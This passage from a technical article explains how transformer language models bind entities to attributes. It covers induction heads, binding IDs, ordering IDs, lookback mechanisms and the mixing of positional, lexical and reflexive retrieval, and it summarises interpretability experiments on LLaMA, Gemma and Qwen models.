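Softmax gets close to (2, 5) with the plain jam query, whereas the exact vector had to take the pie role into account. However, the head needs a separate score for each key, so the model has to store every pair separately. With 64 entries in each key and value, a single matrix M takes 4,096 numbers, while separate storage takes 128 numbers per pair. Separate storage is smaller for fewer than 32 pairs, but for 10,000 tokens it takes 1.28 million numbers per head.

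*Key-value memory in the brain* places these designs in one family. Each compares a query with the keys, passes the scores through a "separation operator" that pushes similar memories apart, and uses the result to weight the values. Leaving the scores unchanged gives linear attention, applying softmax gives the transformer's attention, and selecting only the highest score gives the zero-temperature reading described earlier.

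Using a threshold gives sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva described in 1988. Its addresses are random, so similar addresses do not systematically lead to similar contents, roughly as in a computer's memory. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) showed that softmax attention approximates Kanerva's design under certain conditions on the data, and found that these conditions hold in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The main idea behind attention therefore appeared in theories of memory well before the transformer.

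### Keys and values in the brain

*Key-value memory in the brain* proposes more broadly that brains also separate keys from values. The hippocampus, a region essential for remembering events, would store the keys, and the neocortex would store the values. A small simulation illustrates the advantage of this separation. Its keys and values were pairs of numbers, and training adjusted them so that each key retrieved the right one of two target vectors. The keys moved to opposite quadrants, which made them easy to tell apart, while the values moved to the targets.

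Some findings about human memory fit this division. People can often judge whether they know the answer to a trivia question before they can produce it. In a key-value memory, a query could match a key before the system retrieves the value. In another experiment, people studied a series of lists and then had to recall the one before the latest. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the latest one. This suggests that people forgot items because others from the same list interfered with retrieval, not because newer items had replaced them.

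These findings are compatible with a key-value memory but do not establish that the brain has one. The article calls the connections "speculative" and notes that nobody has yet tested one of its predictions, that certain changes pushing similar memories apart should be reversible. The algebra connecting linear attention to the associator holds either way, because it does not depend on how neurons work.

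### Where softmax attention does its binding

Softmax attention connects a key to its value by computing both from the residual stream at the same position, and never multiplies one by the other. If someone shuffled the values among the positions but left the keys in place, the queries would still match the right keys, but the head would return the wrong values.

Shared position can only connect information that is already at that position. In "Pete loves jam", the key and value at "jam" initially depend only on the word "jam", so something, such as the early head in the route described earlier, must first bring "Pete" there.

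The simplest known example of this two-step process is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models. Suppose the text is "Bob tall Ann short Bob" and the model has to predict the next word.

1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the word there. At "tall", it adds information that the previous word was "Bob". The matrices of the head write this in different directions of the residual stream from those that represent "tall", so the two don't get confused.
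2. A head in the second layer computes its keys from the information about the previous word, and its values from the word at the position itself. At the last word, its query represents "Bob".

| Position | Word | Key in the second layer | Value in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | (no previous word) | Bob |
| 2 | tall | Bob | tall |
| 3 | Ann | tall | Ann |
| 4 | short | Ann | short |
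| 5 | Bob | short | Bob |

The query for "Bob" matches the key at position 2, so the head returns "tall". The query does not match the first "Bob", because the head compares it with the word before each position, not the word at that position. If the last word were "Ann", the query would match the key at position 4 and the head would return "short".

In Smolensky's terms, "Bob" is the role and "tall" is the filler. The first head creates the binding by bringing "Bob" to the position of "tall", and the second head uses it. A single attention layer can't do both, because each of its keys depends only on the word at that position and the position itself. Elhage and colleagues also tested induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the heads still predicted the repetition. Training could not have linked those tokens, so the connection must have come from the text.

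The variable here is only "the word that came after Bob". In "Bob is very tall", the first head copies "Bob" to "is", so a query for "Bob" returns "is". To answer "How is Bob?", a model needs a head that chooses its source by grammar or meaning, or several steps of copying. It doesn't have to move the name at all if it can mark "Bob" and "tall" with matching tags, as the binding IDs in the next section do.

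### Attention as soft unbinding

*Attention as Binding*, published in December 2025, interprets the whole transformer in these terms. Queries and keys represent roles, and values represent fillers. The attention weights perform a "soft" unbinding that retrieves a filler by the similarity of its role to the query. The residual stream adds many bound pairs together, as Smolensky's sum does. On this view, crosstalk between roles may cause a model to confuse two variables in a logical argument.

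The article is a conceptual synthesis without proofs or experiments. It suggests that attention comes closest to true unbinding when the keys are nearly orthogonal and most of the weight falls on a few positions, but it leaves open the exact conditions under which the two are equivalent. Other work supports some parts of the interpretation better than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Attention without softmax reads a sum of outer products of values and keys | Algebraic identity, which Schlag and colleagues derive |
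| The keys and values in that sum correspond to roles and fillers | Follows from the same identity |
| Softmax attention is a soft form of unbinding | Analogy, good when one position gets nearly all the weight |
| The residual stream adds bound pairs together | Hypothesis about trained models |
| Errors in reasoning come from crosstalk between roles | Prediction that the article does not test |

The analogy is weakest at the step that creates a binding. The article describes the attention weights as binding coefficients, but a weight measures how well a query matches a key. Shared position already determines which value belongs to which key, and the weight doesn't change that. A head's output also doesn't automatically contain a bound pair. When the head in the jam example returns (2, 5), the vector identifies Pete but doesn't show that he is the one who loves jam. The output matrix has to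 write "Pete" in directions reserved for that role, or the network has to record the role in some other way. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models do this.

### Role-filler structure in trained networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such structure in a wide range of networks. They chose a set of possible roles, such as a letter's place in a list, then trained a separate model to imitate the network's internal vectors. This model could only produce linear transformations of sums of tensor products. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with the imitations and checked whether its output was still correct.

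The first experiments used four types of small network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When the role of each letter was its position counted from both ends, the imitations gave the right output more than 99% of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. Imitations that recorded the letters but not their order did badly on these tasks, but worked well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The 21 roles based on position did better than 729 roles based on neighbouring letters, so their success doesn't simply come from having more parameters to adjust.

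McCoy and colleagues studied the vector that a language model computes at the full stop ending a sentence. If this vector represents the whole sentence, shared position cannot show which noun is the subject and which the object, because both are represented at the same position. In seven language models, a separately trained decoder could reconstruct simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from this vector, and equally well from the imitation. For more complex sentences, the decoder did better with the imitations than with the real vectors. With vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it got 71% of the sentences exactly right from the real vectors and 96% from the imitations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have a role-filler structure plus some noise that the imitations leave out. However, the decoder is not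 part of the language model, so this experiment doesn't show that the model uses the structure.

McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS directly on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. In the Python task, the model had to connect variable names with the lists assigned to them. The researchers replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer. With the best set of roles, accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the unmodified model's. In this set, the roles depended on the task, and the vector at each word represented that word and all the earlier ones.

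They also edited single bindings by subtracting the vector for one role-filler pair and adding the vector for another. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, for example, should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", moving "polite" to the economists made the model treat them as the polite ones. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. The model's answers therefore depend on the structure the method finds, though not as exactly as a symbolic program's would.

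McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits but changed only the vectors at the word's own position, leaving its traces at later words unchanged. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but changing a word's role worked much less often. A word's identity seems to be mostly at its own position, while information about its role is spread over many positions. An induction head relies on a single position for each pair, so it can be only part of how GPT-OSS handles structure.

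McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network has a separate feature for each combination, such as "cats as subject", like the unit that fires only for red squares. They left certain pairs out when they trained the imitation model, then tested it on vectors containing those pairs. If the network gave every combination an unrelated vector, the imitation model could not have predicted the missing ones. In nearly all cases it did much better than guessing. The exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the small transformers.

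These results support role-filler structure more strongly than they support multiplication. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the networks compute tensor products. Their method also cannot tell tensor products from holographic reduced representations and other related schemes, because all of these are special cases of what the imitation model can produce. Even the first step of an induction head qualifies. After it, the residual stream at "tall" contains

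vector for "tall" + A × vector for "Bob"

where A is the product of the head's output and value matrices. We get the same vector if we put "tall" and "Bob" into separate columns of a tensor product, then apply a linear transformation that leaves the first column alone, multiplies the second by A and adds the two. A network can therefore produce this structure by copying and adding, with no operation that multiplies a filler by a role.

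A network with role-filler structure can also fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training data, and the networks often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may shape the vectors only for combinations in the training data. Their own test left role-filler pairs out of the imitation model's training data but not out of the networks', so it doesn't show that a network can bind a word to a role that the word never had in the network's training data.

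## Tags that link entities to attributes inside language models

An induction head links two words by copying one of them to the position of the other. A model can also link two words by adding the same tag to the vector at each. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", the vectors at "Ann" and "pie" would contain one tag, and the vectors at "Pete" and "jam" another. The model would identify who loves jam by matching the tag at "jam" to the one at "Pete". Researchers have found tags like these in pretrained language models, and changing the tags changes the models' answers.

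### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, called the tags binding IDs. They mostly studied LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, with short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand before it can answer "Bangkok". Their hypothesis has three parts:

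1. The model gives each pair an ID, which doesn't depend on the particular name or country.
2. The vectors at "Alice" represent both the name and ID 0, and the vectors at "France" represent both the country and ID 0. The vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" contain ID 1 in the same way.
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country that has Bob's ID.

If this is right, the vectors at "France" contain nothing else that affects the answer. Feng and Steinhardt replaced them with the vectors at the first country in another text and kept the vectors at all other positions fixed. The model then placed Alice in the capital of the new country and still gave the right city for Bob.

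The hypothesis also implies that the vectors' positions shouldn't affect the answers. LLaMA uses position information only when attention compares vectors, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Swapping the countries' positions had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured the later country whichever person the question was about.

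The next test changed only the IDs. Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model simply adds the ID to the word:

vector at "France" = vector for France + ID 0

vector at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + ID 1

The country parts have the same average in both places over many texts, so subtracting one place's average from the other's leaves ID 1 − ID 0. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which swaps the IDs but leaves the countries where they are. The model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often the answers still agreed with the original text, after correcting for the model's bias toward later countries.

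| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most informative. Accuracy recovered after the second exchange because Alice and France again had matching IDs. If the first exchange had merely damaged the model, the second should have lowered accuracy further.

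Exchanging the IDs also affected later reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the text states where Elizabeth lives, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model has to name Elizabeth's favourite colour. Exchanging one set of IDs cut accuracy from 0.73–0.79 to 0.24–0.28. Exchanging both sets restored it to at least 0.71.

Feng and Steinhardt then examined which vectors can serve as IDs. In texts with three pairs, the differences between the IDs span a plane. The researchers removed the difference between the IDs of two pairs, which reduced LLaMA-13B's accuracy to chance, and then gave each pair a new ID from somewhere on the plane. Accuracy recovered whenever the two new IDs were far enough apart, even if they matched none of the original IDs. When they were close together, the model was right only about half the time. Binding IDs therefore occupy a continuous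 subspace, in which nearby IDs are hard to tell apart. A computer, by contrast, can distinguish memory address 1000 from 1001 as easily as from 5000.

Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare the IDs, and later work supports this. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that queries and keys both cluster by the order of items, and that the query clusters line up with the key clusters, which a head would need in order to match them. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), shifting the IDs in either the queries or the keys redirected attention to another pair.

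### A small circuit that fetches values

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) searched LLaMA-13B for the components that retrieve a variable's value. The model has 1,600 attention heads and 40 feed-forward layers. It was given simple arithmetic problems with variables, such as computing x + y after a text that sets x to 43 and y to 21.

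The components that fetch the value of x should meet two requirements. If the experimenter replaces their outputs with those from a text where x is 62, the answer should change to 83. If the replacement comes from a text that asks for x − y instead, the answer should remain 64, because the value of x is the same. The second requirement rules out components that carry the finished result.

Davies and colleagues trained a weight for every component, with a penalty that kept the selection small, and this selected nine heads and one feed-forward layer. On new problems, replacing the outputs of these components changed the answer as required 84% of the time and left it alone after a change of operation 82% of the time, judged by the first digit. The same ten components also worked for multiplication, which the search had not included, with scores of 84% and 91%. When Davies and colleagues dropped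 the second requirement, the search selected ten feed-forward layers instead. Replacing their outputs changed the answer as required 93% of the time, but left it alone after a change of operation only 11% of the time. These layers probably contain the result of the calculation rather than the value of x.

The same few components thus fetch the value for several operations, much as the same C instruction can read `i` for an addition or a multiplication. The experiment does not show how the heads find which of the values in the text is the right one.

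### Order of mention

The tags may encode the order in which entities appear. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave several models lists of seven items in lettered boxes. One list starts with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and after the seventh item comes the unfinished phrase "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the final phrase and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction tracked the order of the boxes, with vectors for the first box at one end and vectors for the seventh at the other. They call this code an ordering ID.

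To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers shifted the vector for the first box along it in equal steps. In one example, the items in order were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for Box Z | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The answer moved down the list, but it repeated "map" and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID corresponds to a range of values, so steps of equal size can land in the same range twice or skip a range.

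The direction might have encoded a token's position in the text instead of the order of the items. Dai and colleagues therefore put varying amounts of filler before the list, which moved every token but left the order unchanged. The direction still correlated highly with the order and almost not at all with the amount of filler. This also fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that exchanging the apparent positions of two names did not change the answers. The order is already part of the vector, so the order information moves with the vector.

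Ordering IDs are like labels that the model gives to items whether or not it will need the labels. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that the items and boxes were unrelated ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), the ordering IDs were almost as clear as before. An ordering ID therefore does not by itself record that the coffee is in Box Z. That link depends on a later step that pairs matching labels.

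A single number per person is not enough when each person has several attributes. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, Jose's number does not distinguish Austin from Berlin. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B use something like a grid. One direction encodes the person and another the relation, so Berlin is in the cell for the second person and second relation. When the researchers moved the vector at "Berlin" across the grid, the model favoured "Berlin" most strongly while the vector was in its original cell. Larger disturbances within the grid's subspace significantly reduced accuracy, while disturbances in random directions had little or no effect.

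### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues traced how a model uses ordering IDs from the start of a story to the final answer. They found a recurring pattern, the lookback, in which the model makes two copies of one piece of information:

1. An early word has some reference information, such as "second character". This is the source.
2. Attention copies the reference to a later word, where it serves as an address. The same vector also contains the payload, the information that the model may need later.
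3. Attention copies the reference to the position where the model will need the payload. This copy serves as the pointer.
4. A head at that position computes its query from the pointer. The query matches the key that the head computes from the address, and the head brings back the payload. This is dereferencing.

The copies don't have to be identical. They only need a high dot product after the query and key matrices have transformed them.

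In one of the stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that it finds the answer with two lookbacks, both from the final colon after "Answer" to the word "coffee".

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer at the colon | Second character, second object | Second drink |
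| Address at "coffee" | Second character, second object | Second drink |
| Payload at "coffee" | Second drink | The word "coffee" |

The binding lookback identifies which drink the question is about, and its payload becomes the pointer for the answer lookback. This is indirection, since the model retrieves one reference and then uses it to retrieve something else.

The story comes before the question, so the model has to prepare addresses before the question determines which ones it will need. It also can't store the answer at "Carla", because "coffee" comes later in the text. But *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the vector at "Carla" can contain an address that the model later attaches to "coffee". That position may therefore be necessary for the answer even if a probe fails to find the drink there.

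An induction head needs only one copy because its query comes from the word already at the last position. The colon at the end of the restaurant story has no such connection with Carla, so attention has to copy the reference to both the colon and "coffee".

### Telling a pointer from a copied answer

The strongest evidence for the answer lookback comes from an interchange intervention on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with the same design as the earlier jam example. The original story is the one above, whose answer is "coffee". The counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the colon in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run, one layer at a time.

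| What the new vector contributes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | coffee |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The answer itself | tea |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer |

The model consistently answered "beer" when the vector was replaced at any layer from 34 to 52, but answered "tea" in all 80 cases when it was replaced after layer 56. The fetch therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56.

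"Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, and the counterfactual story doesn't mention it. The new vector therefore can't have contained the word, so the model must have fetched "beer" from the original story. If the vector at the colon had already contained a copy of the answer at layer 40, the swap would have produced "tea". The C program from the beginning works the same way. If we copy the number 1000 from `ptr` into another computer, `*ptr` returns whatever that computer has in cell 1000, but if we copy the value 5, we still get 5. Swapping only a small subspace of the vector also produced "beer".

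Stories built from one template have their drinks in similar places, so the vector could still contain a token's position rather than "first drink". A test on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, makes this unlikely. Prakash and colleagues took a vector from a story whose answer was its first option, "thrilling plot", and put it into an unrelated story whose answer was its second option, "almond milk". When they did this between layers 33 and 51, the model's answer changed to the second story's first option, "oat milk".

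To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the two sentences of the story without changing any names or drinks. They then replaced the vector at each drink with the vector at the same drink in the reversed story. The new vector at "beer" marked it as belonging to the second character and second object. When asked about Carla, the model looked back to that vector and answered "beer". The effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38.

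Another experiment shows that the pointer and the address have a common source. Prakash and colleagues changed the ordering IDs at the characters and objects in the story, but froze the vectors at the drinks. This changed the pointer but not the addresses, and the model chose the other drink. The effect appeared at layers 20 to 34. Without the freeze, the addresses changed along with the pointer, and the model mostly kept its original answer. Similarly, moving a value to a new memory cell in C doesn't change the program's output if every pointer to it changes too.

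The same pattern appeared when the story added that one character could see the other. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues took vectors from a story with this statement and put them into one without it. Swapping the vectors at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink, and so did swapping those at the question and answer after layer 31. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both did. We would expect this if one set of vectors contained an address and the other the matching pointer. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves.

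Repeating the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct revealed the same mechanism, so it doesn't seem to be peculiar to one model.

### How much the tags resemble addresses

The tags are small. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five of the thousands of directions in the residual stream are enough to identify both the entity and the relation. But the payloads in these experiments are also small, usually a single word or the order of one. The experiments don't show that such a tag can lead to a long description, which is what Hinton wanted reduced descriptions to do.

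The tags are arbitrary in that they don't depend on the words they mark. Feng and Steinhardt's ID vectors worked across many names and countries. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests this more strictly by estimating the IDs on one half of the entities and applying them to the other half. But the tags are not fully arbitrary, because an ordering ID depends on where the item comes in the text, whereas a C program can put `i` in any free cell. The part of the tag that encodes the relation also reflects meaning. Dai and colleagues found in 2026 that jobs introduced by "works as" and "serves as" had similar codes, while those introduced by "hates being" had different ones. In this respect the tag resembles Hinton's address whose first bit shows the type of data.

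Evidence on whether ID vectors can be reused across tasks is more mixed. Feng and Steinhardt took ID vectors from several tasks and used them in the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the ID vectors | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| Capitals, with all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
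| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| People and their biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

IDs from the food and shape tasks worked well, even though those texts have nothing to do with capitals. IDs from the biographies worked worst, but each biography is about a sentence long, and the method assumes that an attribute is a single token.

Other results suggest that models reuse the scheme more than the exact vectors. Prakash and colleagues found ordering IDs in both the restaurant stories and BigToM, but in different subspaces. In the grid experiments, a method trained to read the codes in one subject area worked unevenly in others, and improved when the researchers first shifted the vectors to account for the new subject. A C pointer doesn't depend on subject matter in this way, since address 1000 refers to the same cell whatever the program is about.

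### Short stories and selected successes

Most of this evidence comes from short texts built from templates, because an interchange intervention needs pairs of texts that differ in one respect and still make sense. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a BigToM story in which someone opens a gate and causes a flood. If the gate stays closed in the counterfactual version, the rest of the story becomes unintelligible. But a mechanism that works in templates may be less important in ordinary prose. When Dai and colleagues looked for their grid in a set of real documents, they found signs of it only where the text resembled their training examples.

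With only two characters, it is also hard to tell what a tag means, because "second" and "not the first" predict the same answers. Prakash and colleagues repeated the tests with three characters, objects and drinks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and again found both lookbacks. However, none of their three models could reliably handle three characters once the story specified who could see whom. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that order becomes an unreliable guide to items in the middle of longer lists. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) still treats order of mention as the way language models address facts.

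The lookback experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they explain how Llama-3-70B-Instruct succeeds, which it does about 95% of the time when neither character can see the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 35% of the time on the same stories. The smaller model might not form the tags, might fail to match them, or might have trouble with the instructions. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three other small models on completing texts with two people and two cities. Pythia 1B gave the right city 49% of the time, OLMo 1B 79% and OLMoE 1B-7B 91%. Heads that attend to the previous token were the most important in both OLMo models, but not in Pythia.

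None of these experiments explains how a model creates the tags. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their 2024 and 2026 papers.

### Linking an answer to its letter

A language model might link the options in a multiple-choice question to their letters without using binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt tested Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In one version of the question, C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and in the other the letters were swapped. They copied only the vectors for the last part of each option word and the space after it from one version to the other. If these vectors had contained just the word and a binding ID, they would have been the same in both versions, and copying them would have had no effect. Instead, it almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. The model had apparently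 stored a copy of the letter itself at the option, rather than a binding ID that would serve as a pointer to it.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied the more usual format, with the question first and four options after it. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions and on a simple task in which the question contains the answer. Probes could identify the winning option from the vector at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer".

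Wong and colleagues tested whether this vector represented the option or its letter by shuffling the letters while keeping the options in the same order. At the line break, the probes could still predict the winning option's position in the list but not its letter. Just before the answer, they could predict the letter but not the position. The models seem to choose an option first and find its letter later. This fits earlier evidence, cited by Wong and colleagues, that a model computes the number of the correct option and then dereferences it to get the letter.

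Interventions complicate this account, because replacing the winner's code at the line break after the last option barely changed the answer, while replacing it at the opening bracket just before the answer had a large effect. The early code may be a by-product, or the model may have the same information elsewhere, possibly in a separate signal at the end of each option that marks whether it is correct. Wong and colleagues swapped the letters of two options, then moved this signal to the option that now had the correct option's old letter. The model's original preference for that letter partly returned, scoring 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen on a scale where 1 is a full return.

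If choosing an option and finding its letter are separate steps, a model can choose the right option and still give the wrong letter. Wong and colleagues warn that a model that answers a multiple-choice question wrongly may therefore have had trouble with the format rather than failed to understand the question.

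## Lookup by order, by content and by direct pointer

A tag that means "second" is enough to find Pete in a text about two people, but in a text about twenty, a tag that means "eleventh" may lead to the tenth or twelfth person instead. Language models compensate by also using other information in the same lookup, such as the word in the question. All of these kinds of information normally lead to the same item, so researchers have to make them point to different items to see which one a model uses.

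### One swap, four possible answers

*Mixing Mechanisms*, by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, uses an interchange intervention on two short lists. The base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The right answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers take the vector at the last position of the source text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, and use it to replace the vector at the same position and layer in the base text.

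| What the new vector contributes | Route | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | None | tea |
| "Second group" | Positional | jam |
| The word "Ann" | Lexical | ale |
| A reference to the word "pie" | Reflexive | pie |

Positional retrieval uses a group's place in the list, like the ordering IDs described earlier. For example, Ann is in the second group of the source text, so positional retrieval leads to jam, which is in the second group of the base text. Lexical retrieval uses the word from the question to find the group that contains it. Reflexive retrieval follows a reference to the answer word itself, wherever that word occurs in the list.

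Lexical retrieval is the most obvious method, but the left-to-right rule sometimes makes it impossible. It works for "What does Tim love?" because "tea" comes after "Tim", so the position of "tea" can store his name as a key. It fails for "Who loves tea?" because the position of "Tim" comes before "tea" and so can't store "tea" as a key. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model instead copies a reference to "Tim" forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model finds the earlier "tea", copies the reference to the last position and uses it there to fetch "Tim".

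Experiments that block attention between chosen positions support this sequence. In questions where the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the question's key word from attending to the same word in the list and to the token after it. Blocking attention to the other words in the group had no effect. Lexical retrieval doesn't need this extra step, because the word it uses is already in the question. When the answer came after the word in the question, accuracy stayed at 90% even if that word couldn't attend to any of the listed items at any layer.

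### A pointer whose target is missing

The answer "pie" in the table is ambiguous, because the new vector could contain either the word "pie" itself or a reference to it. The left-to-right rule doesn't rule out copying, since a model could answer "Who loves tea?" by copying the name "Tim" forward to "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source text so that Ann loves cod, a word absent from the base text. If the vector contains a copied answer, the model should now output "cod", whereas a reference to "cod" would have no target in the base text.

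In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, the swap at the last layer before the fetch did not make the model answer "cod", but the swap one layer later did. The later result shows that the model does not simply avoid words missing from its text. Before the fetch, the vector therefore seems to contain a reference that the model cannot follow in the base text. Blocking attention to the answer word, instead of removing it from the text, produced the same difference between the two layers.

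Softmax attention has no way to signal that nothing matched. In this experiment, when the target of the lexical or reflexive route was missing, Gemma-2-2b relied on the order of the groups instead and gave an answer from near the position that the source text had marked. A user would see an ordinary wrong answer, with no sign that one of the lookups had failed.

### Order fades in the middle of a list

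The full study covers ten tasks and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the models did all ten tasks and the others did two. In most tasks, each group has three members, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument.

With 20 groups, the models relied almost entirely on position when the new vector marked the first or last group. In the middle of the list, position explained only about 20% of their answers. In its place, the models used mainly reflexive retrieval if the answer came first within its group, mainly lexical retrieval if it came last, and both if it was in between. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions exactly but clustered around the marked group. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same U-shaped curve for positional retrieval in Gemma-2-2b.

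Studies with only two groups could not have found this weakness, because each group is either first or last. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, position had less and less effect for groups in the middle. Adding groups also lengthens the text, so they padded the shorter texts with filler sentences to match the length of one with 20 groups. The pattern still depended mainly on the number of groups.

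*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* offers an explanation for the weak middle. It measures how the vector at the end of a question changes when the question switches from one fact in a list to another, and averages this change over many texts. Adding the average change to the vector at the end of a question about a new text with four facts should make the model answer about a different fact. This worked 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

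In lists of up to eight facts, the codes for successive positions form a chain, with the later ones closer together. The closer a code was to its nearest neighbour, the less often adding the vector led to the right fact. In Qwen, the success rate was 82–95% for the first fact. It dropped towards the middle of the list and, in most lists, rose slightly at the end.

These codes represent the order of facts, not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the vector for a question about the person was closer to the code for the fact's position than to the code for the name's position.

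Models also recall pairs less accurately as lists grow. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* measures how many pairs a model can hold before its recall falls halfway to chance. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the size raised the number by about three quarters. A coarser test of Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters found no such growth, with limits between 3 and 6 pairs. Neither test shows whether lookup by order, by content or by direct pointer failed.

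### Adding the three signals together

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the behaviour in an equation that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes lead to. A softmax over the scores gives the probability of each answer.

The positional term is a bell curve N centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also get part of the score. Its width is

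σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups and the researchers fit α, β and γ to the data. This lets the curve be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The lexical term adds w_lex to group i_L and nothing to any other group, because the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The reflexive term does the same for group i_R. The weights w_lex and w_ref can vary with the group, while w_pos is a single number.

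In the example with Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim, i_P is 2, i_L is 1 and i_R is 3. Suppose, for illustration, that w_pos is 10, σ is 1, w_lex is 2 and w_ref is 3.

| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 2.42 | 2 | 0 | 4.42 | 0.23 |
| jam | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 0.15 |
| pie | 2.42 | 0 | 3 | 5.42 | 0.62 |
| tea | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.005 |

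"Jam" has the highest positional score, but "pie" wins because it gets the reflexive bonus as well as a share of the bell curve.

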